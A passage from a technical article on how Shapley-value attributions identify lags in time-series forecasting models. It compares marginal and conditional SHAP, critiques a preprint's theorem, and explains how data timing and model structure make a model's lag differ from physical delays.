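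Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue for conditional values because they want $v(S)$ to be close to the model's prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The conditional expectation is the best guess at that prediction because it minimises the squared error. Someone who knows only that the invented river's flow was 3 two days ago should expect a forecast of 2.4, whereas the marginal version uses 0. Aas and colleagues warn that assuming the inputs are independent can produce very wrong explanations even for a linear model.

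By "wrong" they mean far from the conditional values, which they define as the true Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues make the opposite choice in their experiments. They compare both versions with known contributions in linear models, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of human activity, and conclude that the marginal version is better. But they calculate the known contributions with the linear formula, which gives the marginal values. Tests like these measure how well a program calculates one version but cannot show which version an analyst should want.

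Another argument for conditional values does not depend on the definition. Marginal values require the model's output for combinations of inputs that may never occur. Frye and colleagues give the example, from their census data, of a never-married person whose relationship is "husband". A table of lagged rain could produce a row with 60 millimetres yesterday and a three-day total of 0. A linear formula can handle such a row, but a neural network or a set of decision trees has had no similar rows to learn from, so its output may be arbitrary. An attribution that averages such outputs can be a poor guide to how the model handles real storms.

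In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) accept both versions for different purposes. In one test, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by each version of the Shapley values. They then set up to ten features to their averages, in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This had to happen for a linear score, because a feature's marginal value is exactly the change in the score when that feature is set to its average. Still, that change is what an applicant needs to know about the bank's model.

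Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to pick one input from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. The marginal ranking also recovered more of the 40 when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads coefficients across correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

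The gene result applies poorly to the timing of a spike. A list of genes for further tests can still be useful if it includes some correlated neighbours, but when credit spreads to neighbouring lags, an analyst cannot tell which lag the model uses. The attributions also depend on which columns the explanation includes. In the same paper, a linear model predicted the risk of dying within five years without using body mass index. Adding the index to the explanation gave it conditional credit and reduced the importance of the other features, just as a third lag changed the attributions in the invented example.

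Marginal Shapley values are better for finding the lag a model uses, provided the model gives sensible predictions for the input combinations they test. Conditional values can help show whether an excluded variable still affects predictions through its correlates. Neither version measures the physical delay. The conditional credit of +1.2 comes from the river's autocorrelation and would be the same whether rain took an hour or a week to reach the gauge.

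Chen and colleagues also suggest rebuilding models around independent inputs, for which the two versions agree. For the invented river, the modeller could keep the flow of two days ago and replace yesterday's flow with the surprise $x_1 - r\,x_2$. Both versions then give lag 2 a share of $b\,r\,x_2$ and the surprise a share of $b\,(x_1 - r\,x_2)$, the same split as revealing the earlier lag first. The forecasts stay the same, but the rewritten formula uses lag 2, so lag 2's marginal attribution for 12 March rises from 0 to +2.4.

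### Three small models and a theorem

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July 2026, argues that SHAP and similar methods cannot reliably identify which past values a forecasting model uses directly. Its examples resemble the two-lag model. With $x_1$ again for lag 1 and $x_2$ for lag 2, they are

$$f_1 = \beta x_1, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_1 + \gamma x_2, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_1 + \gamma\,(x_1 - \delta x_2).$$

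For $f_1$ and $f_2$, lag 1 equals $\delta x_2$ plus random noise. For $f_3$ there is no noise, so the bracket is always zero in the data and $f_3$ makes the same forecasts as $f_1$. The preprint's position is that lag 2 should score zero under $f_1$ and $f_3$ and above zero under $f_2$. The scores summarise the size of the attributions to lag 2 across the data:

| Method | $f_1$ (should be zero) | $f_2$ (should be above zero) | $f_3$ (should be zero) |
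|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

TimeSHAP and ShapTime adapt SHAP to sequences. FIT and WinIT replace a removed value with a likely one from a learned generator, and Dynamask blends the removed value with nearby ones. These last three methods avoid false credit but barely detect the real use of lag 2, if at all. The pass criteria are strict, since Dynamask's 0.01 under $f_2$ counts as a detection and TS-MULE's 0.01 under $f_1$ counts as a failure.

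KernelSHAP's scores agree with the linear formula. The preprint also reports plain gradients for lag 2 of 0.50 under $f_2$ and 0.25 under $f_3$, which imply that $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are both 0.5. A standard normal variable lies 0.80 from its mean on average. If lag 2 has that distribution, multiplying each gradient by 0.80 gives expected scores of 0.40 and 0.20, close to the reported 0.42 and 0.20.

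The preprint sets two conditions for an acceptable explanation:

- **On-manifold evaluation:** two models that agree on all data that can occur must receive the same attributions.
- **Conditional separation:** an input must receive zero if it gives no further information about the forecast once the other inputs are known.

Its theorem states that SHAP does not, in general, recover the model's direct dependencies. The proof sketch uses $f_1$ and claims that lag 2 receives credit under both marginal and conditional SHAP. This claim is correct for conditional values, as the two-lag derivation shows, but false for marginal values, where KernelSHAP's score of 0.00 in the preprint's own table contradicts it.

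The appendix instead measures how far the expected forecast moves when lag 2 alone becomes known. This is the first step of the conditional calculation, and for $f_1$ it is twice the conditional Shapley value. The preprint calls it "marginal conditioning", although marginal Shapley values involve no conditioning. It then sets $\gamma = -2\beta\delta$, which gives $f_1$ and $f_2$ equal scores on this measure, and extends the result to SHAP. The extension also fails, because for the standardised lags with $b = 1$ and $r = 0.8$, the average size of lag 2's conditional attribution is 0.32 under $f_1$ and 0.63 under $f_2$, and the marginal figures are 0 and 1.28.

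Marginal values meet both conditions when the model is continuous and noise makes every combination of lag values possible. In that case, if lag 2 adds nothing once lag 1 is known, the model's output cannot depend on lag 2, so lag 2 has a marginal value of zero. Two models that agree on all possible data are also the same function, so they get the same attributions. Marginal values can fail these conditions only when some combinations cannot occur, as with $f_3$.

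A single counterexample is enough to prove a theorem of this kind, and $f_3$ could serve as one for the marginal version. But because each lag determines the other exactly, neither adds anything once the other is known. Taken literally, conditional separation therefore requires zero credit for both lags even though the forecast varies from day to day. No method whose attributions add up to the difference between the forecast and its baseline can satisfy that requirement.

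### Models that agree on the observed data

The remaining question in the preprint's case is whether $f_1$ and $f_3$ deserve the same explanation. Suppose a hypothetical river's flow halves every day without exception, and let $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$. Then $f_1 = x_1$ and $f_3 = 1.5\,x_1 - 0.25\,x_2$, with flows in cubic metres per second. If the flow was 20 two days ago and 10 yesterday, both models forecast 10. If a reservoir release then keeps yesterday's flow at 20, $f_1$ forecasts 20 and $f_3$ forecasts 25. Both models fit the past record equally well, but a forecaster who has to work through the release would want to know that they differ. Marginal values can reveal this difference, but conditional values cannot because they depend only on the model's output for data that can occur when the flow always halves.

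The argument for identical explanations is stronger when the relation between the columns is true by construction. A table with rain at lags 1, 2 and 3 may also include the three-day total. One invented model multiplies the total by 0.2, and another multiplies each of the three lags by 0.2, so their forecasts are the same in any weather. But their marginal attributions differ. For the storm of 60 millimetres on 10 March, with average rain of 5 millimetres a day, the first model's attribution for 11 March is +9 for the total, and the second model's are +11, −1 and −1 for the three lags. Adding up the attributions of all four columns gives +9 for both models, which removes a difference with no practical meaning.

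Whether the explanations should match therefore depends on whether the input combinations for which the models' predictions differ could ever occur. Real lags of flow or rain rarely have an exact relationship, but a high correlation has a similar effect. The data then provide little information about how to divide the coefficients between neighbouring lags, and a model trained on different years may divide them differently.

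### Comparisons on trained models

Yang and Chui compared five measures of importance across rainfall lags at the smaller of their two drainage sites, which has a commercial building and car park. Two were observational and interventional SHAP. The other three came from the splits in the XGBoost trees: how much they improved the fit, how many training samples they affected, and how often each input appeared. Yang and Chui calculated the scores for five models, each trained on a different part of the data, and scaled the scores to add up to 1.

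All five measures gave more importance to recent rain, but they differed considerably on how much each 10-minute step mattered. The two SHAP versions also differed from each other. Interventional SHAP and split frequency varied more from one trained model to the next than some of the other measures did. Overlap between neighbouring rain columns may contribute to this variation, since trees trained on slightly different storms can split on different neighbours.

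The comparison affects how far the inferred response times can be trusted. The peaks at 10 minutes for the car park and 40 minutes for the residential catchment both came from observational values, which Yang and Chui used for most of the paper because they took less computation. They compared the two versions only at the car park, so the 40-minute peak has no interventional counterpart. They also calculated the observational values with TreeSHAP, which Aas and colleagues found could be highly inaccurate for dependent inputs. TreeSHAP follows the paths through the trees, so it gives zero to a lag that no tree uses, whereas the exact conditional calculation gave credit to the unused lag 2. The study therefore compares marginal values with a rough approximation of conditional ones. Without known response times, it cannot show which profile better matches how the sites behave.

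At the residential catchment, importance also rose and fell between neighbouring time steps. Yang and Chui consider this implausible, because similar amounts of rain ten minutes apart should have similar effects. They trained 100 models at each of four sample sizes, using data from the car park, and checked whether importance had a single peak across the lags. Larger samples improved accuracy but did not make a single peak more common. Accurate forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a model divides credit realistically between neighbouring lags.

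Survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death or recovery, provides a test with a known answer. In *DynSHAP*, Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026) explain models that use a patient's measurements from a series of visits, treating each measurement in each time period as a separate input. Their conditional estimator draws missing values from linear regressions on the previous period. They simulated 2,000 patients with four inputs, including a strongly autocorrelated biomarker, and trained two neural networks, DySurv and Dynamic-DeepHit.

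| Estimator (root mean squared error, lower is better) | DySurv | Dynamic-DeepHit |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
| Marginal (KernelSHAP) | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
| Random numbers | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |

The conditional estimates were twice as close to the ground truth as the marginal ones for DySurv, but twice as far from it for Dynamic-DeepHit, where they were no better than random numbers by this measure. Anokhina and colleagues calculated the ground truth as conditional values, drawing missing inputs from the distributions that had generated the data. The DySurv result therefore shows that the estimator can approximate conditional values, but it doesn't show that those values describe the network better than marginal ones.

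The Dynamic-DeepHit result is more surprising because the reference values are defined in a way that favours the method that did worse. Errors in the fitted regressions are the more likely cause. For example, one of the four inputs switches from 0 to 1 when treatment starts, and a linear regression with normal noise would fill it in with fractions. Anokhina and colleagues suggest instead that the network may not have learned the linear correlations in the data, but the same trained network produces both the estimates and the reference values. A test on independent data with a linear model also points to the regressions. The marginal estimators matched the exact answer almost perfectly, while the conditional one had an error of about 0.05, which Anokhina and colleagues attribute to false dependencies in the fitted regressions.

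Anokhina and colleagues also applied both versions to records of 312 patients with a liver disease. For Dynamic-DeepHit, the marginal version placed nearly all the credit on the last time period, and the conditional version gave more to earlier ones. Based on the two-lag model, we would expect this pattern if the network relied mainly on the latest visit. They worry that marginal estimators may overstate the importance of recent measurements. But this network feeds the last measurement directly into its final layers as well as including it in the patient's history, so the concentration of credit on recent data may accurately reflect how the network works.

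## Why a model's lag can differ from the physical delay

An explanation can correctly identify the lag a model uses even when that lag differs from the river's physical delay. The difference can come from the columns in the input table, the clock times used for the daily values, how the model was trained, or how far ahead it forecasts.

### Lags missing from the table

An attribution method can only assign influence to inputs the model receives. In *Assessment of machine learning models to predict daily streamflow*, a study of a semiarid catchment, the models received rainfall, temperature, humidity, solar radiation, wind speed and the previous day's flow. The previous day's flow was among the most influential inputs. It was the only past flow value the models received, so the ranking cannot show whether an older one would have mattered more.

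A model that lacks the right lag may still show an effect at the wrong one, because wet days tend to cluster. Suppose the invented river responds only to the rain of two days earlier, at 0.4 cubic metres per second per millimetre, and the table holds only yesterday's rain. Yesterday's rain then helps the forecast only because it is correlated with rain the day before. If that correlation is 0.3, a linear model gives yesterday's rain a coefficient of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. For the storm of 60 millimetres on 10 March, with average rain of 5 millimetres, the attribution on 11 March is 0.12 × 55 = +6.6 cubic metres per second. The river rises on 12 March, so the spike comes a day early.

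Late publication can make recent lags unavailable even when the modeller wants to include them. Suppose the forecast for each date goes out that morning, and the invented rain gauge publishes its totals a day late. The newest total in the forecast for 11 March is then from 9 March. The storm of 10 March first enters the forecast for 12 March, so its spike cannot appear earlier, however fast the river responds. The column names may hide this delay if the modeller dates each total by its day of publication. The rain of 10 March then becomes the entry for 11 March, and the "lag 1" column in the forecast for 12 March holds rain that is two days old.

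Some publication delays are much longer. *Daymet V4 Daily MonthlyLatency*, by Thornton, Shrestha and colleagues, describes daily weather data for North America that are updated once a month with data for a previous month. A forecaster using them on 20 March would have no values from March. According to the National River Flow Archive's *Gauged Daily Flow data*, British flows for the water year 2020/2021 would not normally be available until late summer 2022, although the archive suggests asking the measuring authorities for newer data. A modeller can train on lag 1 from either archive because the gaps have been filled by then, but the finished model could not forecast tomorrow from the same source. A model designed to run on such data can only use inputs that are weeks or months old, so its explanations cannot show shorter lags.

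### Where one day ends and the next begins

Daily totals hide delays of a few hours. Suppose rain is equally likely at any hour and the invented river always responds 6 hours later. Rain after 18:00 then brings a response on the next date. Those six hours are a quarter of the day, so 25% of responses fall on the next date. With a delay of 18 hours, any rain after 06:00 brings a response on the next date, which raises the share to 75%. For any delay of $d$ hours, up to 24, the share of responses that fall on the next date is $d/24$.

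A fixed delay thus becomes a mixture of lags 0 and 1. If the rain in each hour is independent of the rest, a linear model of the 6-hour river learns coefficients for lag 0 and lag 1 in a ratio of 75 to 25 and applies them to every storm. Water from a burst of rain at 10:00 passes the gauge at 16:00 the same day, but the model still predicts a quarter of the rise for the next day, where the lag 1 column shows a spike. The ratio also depends on when in the day rain usually falls. If all the rain fell evenly between 15:00 and 21:00, half the response would come the next day, even with the same 6-hour delay.

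Many rain gauges do not start their day at midnight. *How the Choice of the Starting Time of the Observation Day* (2024) describes the starting time as a frequent and sometimes underestimated problem in work with daily totals. In the British data described in *Gridded estimates of daily and monthly areal rainfall for the United Kingdom* (Tanguy, Dixon and colleagues, 2021), rain labelled 10 March fell between 09:00 on 10 March and 09:00 on 11 March. If the flow day runs from midnight and the delay is 6 hours, only rain between 09:00 and 18:00 brings a response on the labelled date. Rain in the remaining 15 hours, or 62.5% of the day, brings a response on the next date.

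Australian rainfall data use the opposite convention. TERN, an Australian environmental research network, describes daily totals that run from 9am on the previous day to 9am on the current day. If the flow day starts at midnight, some flow responses are dated earlier than the rain that caused them.

| Rain dated D covers | Flow dated D covers | Date of response, 6-hour delay | Date of response, 18-hour delay |
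|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to midnight | Midnight to midnight | 75% D, 25% D+1 | 25% D, 75% D+1 |
| 09:00 on D to 09:00 on D+1 | 09:00 on D to 09:00 on D+1 | 75% D, 25% D+1 | 25% D, 75% D+1 |
| 09:00 on D to 09:00 on D+1 | Midnight to midnight | 37.5% D, 62.5% D+1 | 87.5% D+1, 12.5% D+2 |
| 09:00 on D−1 to 09:00 on D | Midnight to midnight | 37.5% D−1, 62.5% D | 87.5% D, 12.5% D+1 |

The cases in the second and third rows can both occur within Britain. The National River Flow Archive gives the mean flow from 09:00 to 08:59 at some stations and for the calendar day at others. Separate models of two neighbouring rivers with the same 6-hour delay could therefore show mainly lag 0 for one river and mainly lag 1 for the other.

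Oyler and Nicholas, in *Time of Observation Adjustments to Daily Station Precipitation*, measured how much daily rain totals depend on the hour at which the day ends. They took hourly rain from 15 stations in the eastern United States between 2006 and 2015 and added it into daily totals ending at different hours. Totals ending at 07:00 share 7 hours with the midnight totals of the same date, and the two series had a correlation of 0.37. Totals ending at 17:00 share 17 hours, and the correlation was 0.78. If each hour's rain were independent, the correlations would be 7/24 = 0.29 and 17/24 = 0.71. The measured values are a little higher, probably because rain often lasts for several hours.

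The usual corrections can change the shape of a spike as well as its date. One moves every morning total back by a day. Another spreads each total evenly over its 24 hours, then sums the hours by calendar day. A total of 24 millimetres read at 07:00 on 11 March then becomes 17 millimetres on 10 March and 7 on 11 March. If all the rain fell in one hour, the second correction turns one wet day into two, and a lag 1 column would contain two smaller spikes instead of one. Oyler and Nicholas found that most of the adjustments they tested improved the alignment but significantly altered the intensity, frequency or extremes of the rainfall.

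An analyst cannot always look up the boundary between observation days. Oyler and Nicholas compared recorded reading times with hourly data, and 153 of 1,361 stations failed the check. About a tenth of the daily observations from the other stations had no recorded time. At 93 stations, the reading time changed by more than four hours during the 19 years of the study. Such a change could alter a model's best lag partway through a record even if the river stayed the same.

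A trained model can reveal such a shift. In *A note on leveraging synergy in multiple meteorological data sets*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict daily flow in 531 American river basins from three sets of weather data at once. In 325 of the basins, two of the rainfall series, Daymet and Maurer, matched better when one was shifted by a day. To find which lags the network used, Kratzert and colleagues applied integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to an input along a path from a baseline, here zero rain, to the actual values. Averaged over all basins and days, the network had learned to ignore Maurer rain from the forecast date, and the researchers attributed this to the shift. An analyst who had only the Maurer curve could mistake the missing day for a delay in the rivers.

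Corrections to the data can also change a model's lag. *Improvements in Daymet Continental-Scale Gridded Daily Precipitation and Temperature Estimates* reports that version 4 of Daymet reduced errors by dating rainfall one day earlier at stations that report before noon. Rain dated 11 March in an older version would be dated 10 March in version 4. A model retrained on version 4 could use a lag one day longer for the same river.

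Errors in time stamps have the same effect. *Hydrological Open Data*, a set of English river and rainfall records, uses GMT all year, so its values may look an hour old in summer. If only one of two series were converted to local time, the one-hour offset would move about 4% of responses to another date, and a full-day error would move all of them.

### Yesterday's outcome as an input

Many forecasting models receive the previous value of the outcome as well as the driver. Suppose the invented river follows this formula exactly, and a model has learned it:

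$$\text{flow}(t) = 0.5 \times \text{flow}(t-1) + 0.4 \times \text{rain}(t-1)$$

The storm of 60 millimetres on 10 March raises the flow by 24 cubic metres per second on 11 March, compared with the same days without the storm. Half of that rise remains on 12 March, and half of the remainder on 13 March. The attributions change as follows:

| Forecast date (invented data) | Extra flow due to the storm (m³/s) | Change in attribution to rain, lag 1 | Change in attribution to flow, lag 1 |
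|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 24 | +24 | 0 |
| 12 March | 12 | 0 | +12 |
| 13 March | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| 14 March | 3 | 0 | +3 |

The rain column shows a one-day spike on 11 March, but only half of the storm's total effect, 24 out of 48, arrives on that day, and the extra flow is delayed by two days on average. If the coefficient of yesterday's flow were 0.9 instead of 0.5, only a tenth of the effect would arrive on 11 March, and the average delay would be ten days. The rain column would still show a spike of the same height on 11 March.

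Replacing each past flow in the formula with the rain that produced it gives

$$\text{flow}(t) = 0.4\,\text{rain}(t-1) + 0.2\,\text{rain}(t-2) + 0.1\,\text{rain}(t-3) + \dots$$

This version makes the same forecasts but attributes the storm to rain on every date in the table. Past flow is still useful to keep in the table because it reflects how much water the basin is holding, which a short record of rain may miss.

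Published models of real rivers have this structure. In the Santa Lucía Chico basin in Uruguay, hydrologists trained random forests to predict daily flow in two watersheds, using different sets of inputs across 14 experiments. The inputs that ranked highest by Shapley value were the flow one day earlier, the flow two days earlier, and the total rainfall over seven days. The hydrologists interpret the rainfall total as a stand-in for soil moisture, which is plausible, but soil moisture is not a measure of how long water takes to travel. The total does not separate yesterday's rain from rain several days earlier, and the past flows already include much of the effect of recent rain, so a river that responds within hours and one that takes two days could both produce this ranking.

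In *ML-IAM v1.0*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained machine learning models to imitate integrated assessment models, which are large simulations that project energy use and emissions under different policies. Their XGBoost version predicts each output partly from its own two previous values. For carbon dioxide emissions, the previous value was the top input. They warn that a large attribution to a past output reflects how they set up the model, not an outside driver. Their two neural networks received no past outputs, and the carbon price was the top input in both. It was also the leading outside driver in XGBoost. All three versions had an $R^2$ of at least 0.97 on the test data, so the different top inputs do not come from one model failing at the task.

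The comparison is good evidence that a past output's top rank depends on whether the table includes it. It doesn't measure a delay for the carbon price, because Shin and colleagues summed the networks' attributions over all the time steps in the input window. About half of the series also switch from five-year to ten-year steps later in the century, and the models treat all steps as consecutive, so an input labelled "last 5y" can be ten years old.

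Some of the simulations also allow an effect to come before its cause. REMIND and WITCH, two of the integrated assessment models, solve for the whole period at once, using all the assumptions about future years, so emissions in 2030 can respond to the carbon price of 2050. The imitations use only current and earlier inputs, so their explanations cannot attribute emissions to a later price. If current and future prices rise together, the explanations may credit the current price with the future price's effect.

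*A Deep Learning Approach for Spatio-Temporal Forecasting of InSAR Ground Deformation* (Yao, Azadnejad and colleagues, 2025) calculates Shapley values for a model that predicts ground movement in eastern Ireland from past movement alone. The data are satellite measurements taken every six days from 2018 to 2022. The model was built with LightGBM, a library for boosted decision trees, and served as a baseline for the paper's own neural network. The latest measurement, labelled t−1, dominated the predictions, and the influence of older ones fell quickly. Yao and colleagues conclude that the LightGBM model had mainly learned persistence, meaning that the next value will be close to the last.

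This conclusion fits the evidence, but it doesn't identify a physical delay. The table has no column for groundwater extraction, tunnelling or construction, which the paper names as possible causes of ground movement. t−1 would have ranked first whether a building site could have affected the ground within days or over several years. Each row is also a different place with the same forecast date, so the table doesn't follow one place through time. The ranking therefore shows that the latest measurement best predicts which places will be high or low on that date.

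Even the age of the t−1 input is uncertain. The paper's text describes a forecast for the next time step, but the algorithm takes inputs from columns 11 to 311 of the data file and the target from column 313. If the columns are consecutive measurements, the latest input is at least 12 days older than the target, not six.

### Substitute lags and variables

Training can settle on the wrong lag even when the right one is in the table. This differs from the sharing of credit by conditional Shapley values, because here the trained model itself depends on the neighbouring lag. In a linear model with two lags of one variable, correlation between the lags makes each coefficient less certain. For a correlation of $r$, the standard error grows by a factor of

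$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.3 between the lagged inputs, as for the invented rain, increases the standard error of their coefficients by only 5%. A correlation of 0.98, which is plausible for a slowly changing variable such as groundwater level, makes the standard error five times as large, so a few unusual weeks in the training data can determine which lag gets the larger coefficient.

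Many random forests choose each split from a random selection of the columns, so a tree may use a neighbouring lag when the best one is unavailable. With nine columns and three considered at each split, the best lag is unavailable two-thirds of the time. Boosted trees such as XGBoost can search every column at every split, but small differences in the training data can still determine which of two neighbouring lags they use.

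The substitute can also be another variable with its own delay. Suppose the invented river responds to local rain within hours, and storms usually cross a second gauge to the west one day before they reach the local one. If today's local rain is not yet available, a model can use yesterday's western rain instead. The model will show a useful one-day lag, but that lag is the storm's travel time, not the time the water takes to reach the river.

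Real models use some inputs as substitutes for other information. In the Uruguayan experiments, temperature represented the combined effect of humidity, solar radiation and wind speed. In the neural networks of Shin and colleagues, columns that record whether a value is missing ranked high. Different simulations report different variables, so these columns help identify which simulation produced a series. Shin and colleagues note that a high rank for a missing-value column does not mean that the underlying variable is an important driver.

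Some lags in the ground-movement model may not reflect physical delays. For one location, Yao and colleagues show that the measurements at t−293 and t−40 raised the prediction, while those at t−296 and t−297 lowered it. With six-day steps, 293 steps are almost five years. A physical response after exactly that time is hard to believe, especially when measurements a few weeks apart have opposite effects. The table has 300 columns of closely related values, so the trees more likely split on these dates because they happened to separate some locations from others.

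Repeated training shows whether such choices are stable. Some of Yang and Chui's importance scores varied from one trained model to the next. Kratzert and colleagues trained their three-product network ten times from different random starting values, and the pattern of influence by lag was qualitatively similar each time, which is reassuring about the one-day shift between rainfall products. However, that pattern is an average over hundreds of basins and ten years. Kratzert and colleagues acknowledge that one input's influence can be attributed to another, and assume that this largely averages out at that scale. An analyst studying one spike in one river cannot assume this.

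### Forecasts several days ahead

A forecast for three days ahead cannot use yesterday's rain, because when it goes out, "yesterday" is still two days in the future. Counted back from the forecast date, the newest available input is lag 3. For the invented river with past flow, applying the formula three times gives

$$\text{flow}(t) = 0.125\,\text{flow}(t-3) + 0.1\,\text{rain}(t-3) + 0.2\,\text{rain}(t-2) + 0.4\,\text{rain}(t-1)$$

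The last two rainfall values are unknown at the time of the forecast. If each day's rain is independent of the day before, the best replacement for both is the average of 5 millimetres. The attribution to the storm of 10 March is then 0.1 × (60 − 5) = +5.5, and it appears on 13 March. A forecast for one day ahead would attribute +22 to the storm on 11 March. The river is the same in both cases, but the spike in the longer-range forecast comes two days later and is a quarter as high. The longer-range forecasts for 11 and 12 March were made before the storm and could not include it.

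A forecaster can instead apply the one-day formula three times, using each predicted flow as the next day's input. The final forecast for 13 March is the same, but the explanation of the last step differs. That step's inputs are the predicted flow for 12 March and that day's rain, which was average. The explanation therefore assigns the storm's entire contribution of 6 cubic metres per second to "yesterday's flow" and zero to rain. The XGBoost model of Shin and colleagues works this way along each scenario, using its own earlier predictions as inputs after the first few steps.

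Many models forecast several dates at once. Zhao and colleagues point out that most Shapley methods give each variable a single score that combines all its lags and all the forecast dates. For a week of daily forecasts, rain gets one score, even though it may matter mainly for the first two days. To read a lag from such a model, an analyst needs separate attributions for each lag and each number of days ahead.

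A model may also predict whether an event will occur within a window of time. In *Improving debris flow evacuation alerts in Taiwan using machine learning*, Tsai, Irvin and colleagues (2022) predicted debris flows, which are fast-moving mixtures of water, soil and rock. They used 637 rainfall records, 104 of which included a debris flow. Every hour, a random forest used the rainfall in each of the past 96 hours to estimate the probability of a debris flow within the next 12 hours. The latest hour of rain had the largest Shapley values, and most of the top 12 inputs came from the last 14 hours.

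Rain in the latest-hour column could have fallen anywhere from a few minutes to 13 hours before the debris flow, so that column's top rank does not imply a delay of one hour. The 12-hour window also favours recent columns. Suppose a burst of rain sets off a debris flow six hours later. When the burst ends, it is in the latest-hour column and the correct answer is already "yes". The answer stays "yes" as the burst moves through the columns for the second to sixth hours, until the debris flow occurs. If other bursts take two or ten hours, the latest-hour column still signals all of them, while the sixth-hour column misses those that take two. The latest hour can therefore be the best single signal for any mixture of delays up to 12 hours.

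Older rain also contributes. In Tsai and colleagues' cross-validation, the area under the precision–recall curve (1 for a perfect model) rose from 0.573 with six hours of rain to 0.658 with 24 hours and 0.674 with 96. When they tried 55 combinations of hourly rain, daily rain and a weighted rainfall total, the ranking of inputs varied, but the latest hour always had high Shapley values. They call recent rain the strongest determinant of debris flows, but caution that Shapley values describe correlations in the model and do not establish a physical cause. The caution is the safer reading. Recent rain is clearly useful for a 12-hour warning, but estimating the delay would require a model that predicts the hour of each debris flow.

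## Methods that attribute over time, tested on known lags

A day of hourly readings of 14 weather variables gives a forecasting model 336 inputs, one for each variable at each lag. These inputs can form $2^{336}$ groups, far more than any computer could evaluate. Many Shapley methods for time series therefore merge inputs before computing attributions. Each merged unit is one player in Shapley's game, so its inputs are all present or all absent, and it receives a single attribution. An explanation cannot show timing within a player, so the choice of players limits how precisely it can locate a lag.

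### From whole variables to single lags

The coarsest choice is to treat a variable's whole history as one player. *ShaTS* (2025), a method for explaining anomaly detection in industrial equipment, can group inputs this way. In one experiment it computed 44 values, one per sensor or actuator, regardless of window length, so the calculation time barely changed. For the invented river, a single attribution to "rain" could show that rain raised a forecast, but not which day's rain did so.

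*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) can treat time steps as players when explaining recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary of it forward. An explanation of the latest input alone would miss whatever the network had retained from earlier steps, so TimeSHAP masks those steps as well. If each step is a player, the rain and flow of 10 March enter together, so the attribution can show that 10 March mattered but not whether the rain or the flow was responsible. TimeSHAP can also give attributions for whole variables, or for selected cells, where a cell is one variable at one time step.

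Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a network that detects bank account takeovers. On average, the latest transaction accounted for 41% of the score and earlier events for the rest. In one sequence, a change to the account settings four events earlier had an attribution of 0.48, while the current transaction had 0.001. Each step is a login, a transaction or a settings change, so "four events earlier" has no fixed duration.

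To limit the number of players, TimeSHAP merges the oldest events into one. It works back from the latest event, splits the sequence into an older and a newer part at each point, and stops when the attribution to the older part falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.025, the median number of players fell from 138.5 to 14, and the results varied less between repeated runs. But the threshold applies to the older part's total attribution, which can hide effects that cancel out. If rain three weeks ago raised a forecast by 10 and rain four weeks ago lowered it by 10, their total would be zero.

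*WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022) treats each window of consecutive time steps as one player. On 120-hour series, ten-hour windows reduced computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP. A dynamic version adjusts the windows to give more detail at important times. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) suggests using such windows to test whether a forecast of sovereign default responds to a year of gradual decline or to a shock in the last week. Wide windows are adequate for that question, but not for distinguishing a one-day lag from a two-day lag.

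Suppose 60 millimetres of rain fell on the invented river on both 10 and 11 March, and none on 9 March. Two linear models forecast the flow for 12 March. One multiplies the rain from one day earlier by 0.4, and the other multiplies the rain from two days earlier by 0.4. Average rain is 5 millimetres a day, so both forecasts are 0.4 × (60 − 5) = 22 cubic metres per second above the baseline.

| Player (invented data) | Model that uses lag 1 | Model that uses lag 2 |
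|---|---|---|
| Rain at lags 1 to 3 together | +22 | +22 |
| Rain at lag 1 alone | +22 | 0 |
| Rain at lag 2 alone | 0 | +22 |
| Rain at lag 3 alone | 0 | 0 |

The window's attribution is +22 for both models. Averaging the size of its attribution over a long record would not separate them either, because both lags take the same rainfall values, one day apart. Spreading the window's attribution over its days does not help. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) describes the common practice of giving every time point in a segment the same attribution, and adjusts for the segment's length to preserve the total. That would assign +7.3 to each of the three days, including the dry 9 March.

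After an isolated storm, an analyst could tell the models apart by plotting the window's attribution for successive forecast dates. The attribution would peak one day after the storm for one model and two days after it for the other. But because the window is the only player, its attribution is the forecast minus its baseline, so the analyst could plot the forecasts instead, without calculating Shapley values.

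The same limit applies to hourly data. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) group a week of hourly electricity load into seven players, one for each day, so a lag of one hour and a lag of 23 hours belong to the same player. Hertel and colleagues check their explanations against simulated data with known answers, but those answers concern variables such as the hour of day and holidays, not individual lags.

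Raykar, Jati and colleagues (2023), in *TsSHAP*, keep lags separate but explain a substitute for the forecasting model. They train an XGBoost model to reproduce the original model's forecasts from inputs such as the value three steps earlier or the maximum of the last three values, then apply TreeSHAP to that model. Since two models can make nearly the same forecasts from different lags, a spike at lag 3 is evidence that the substitute uses that lag, but the original may not.

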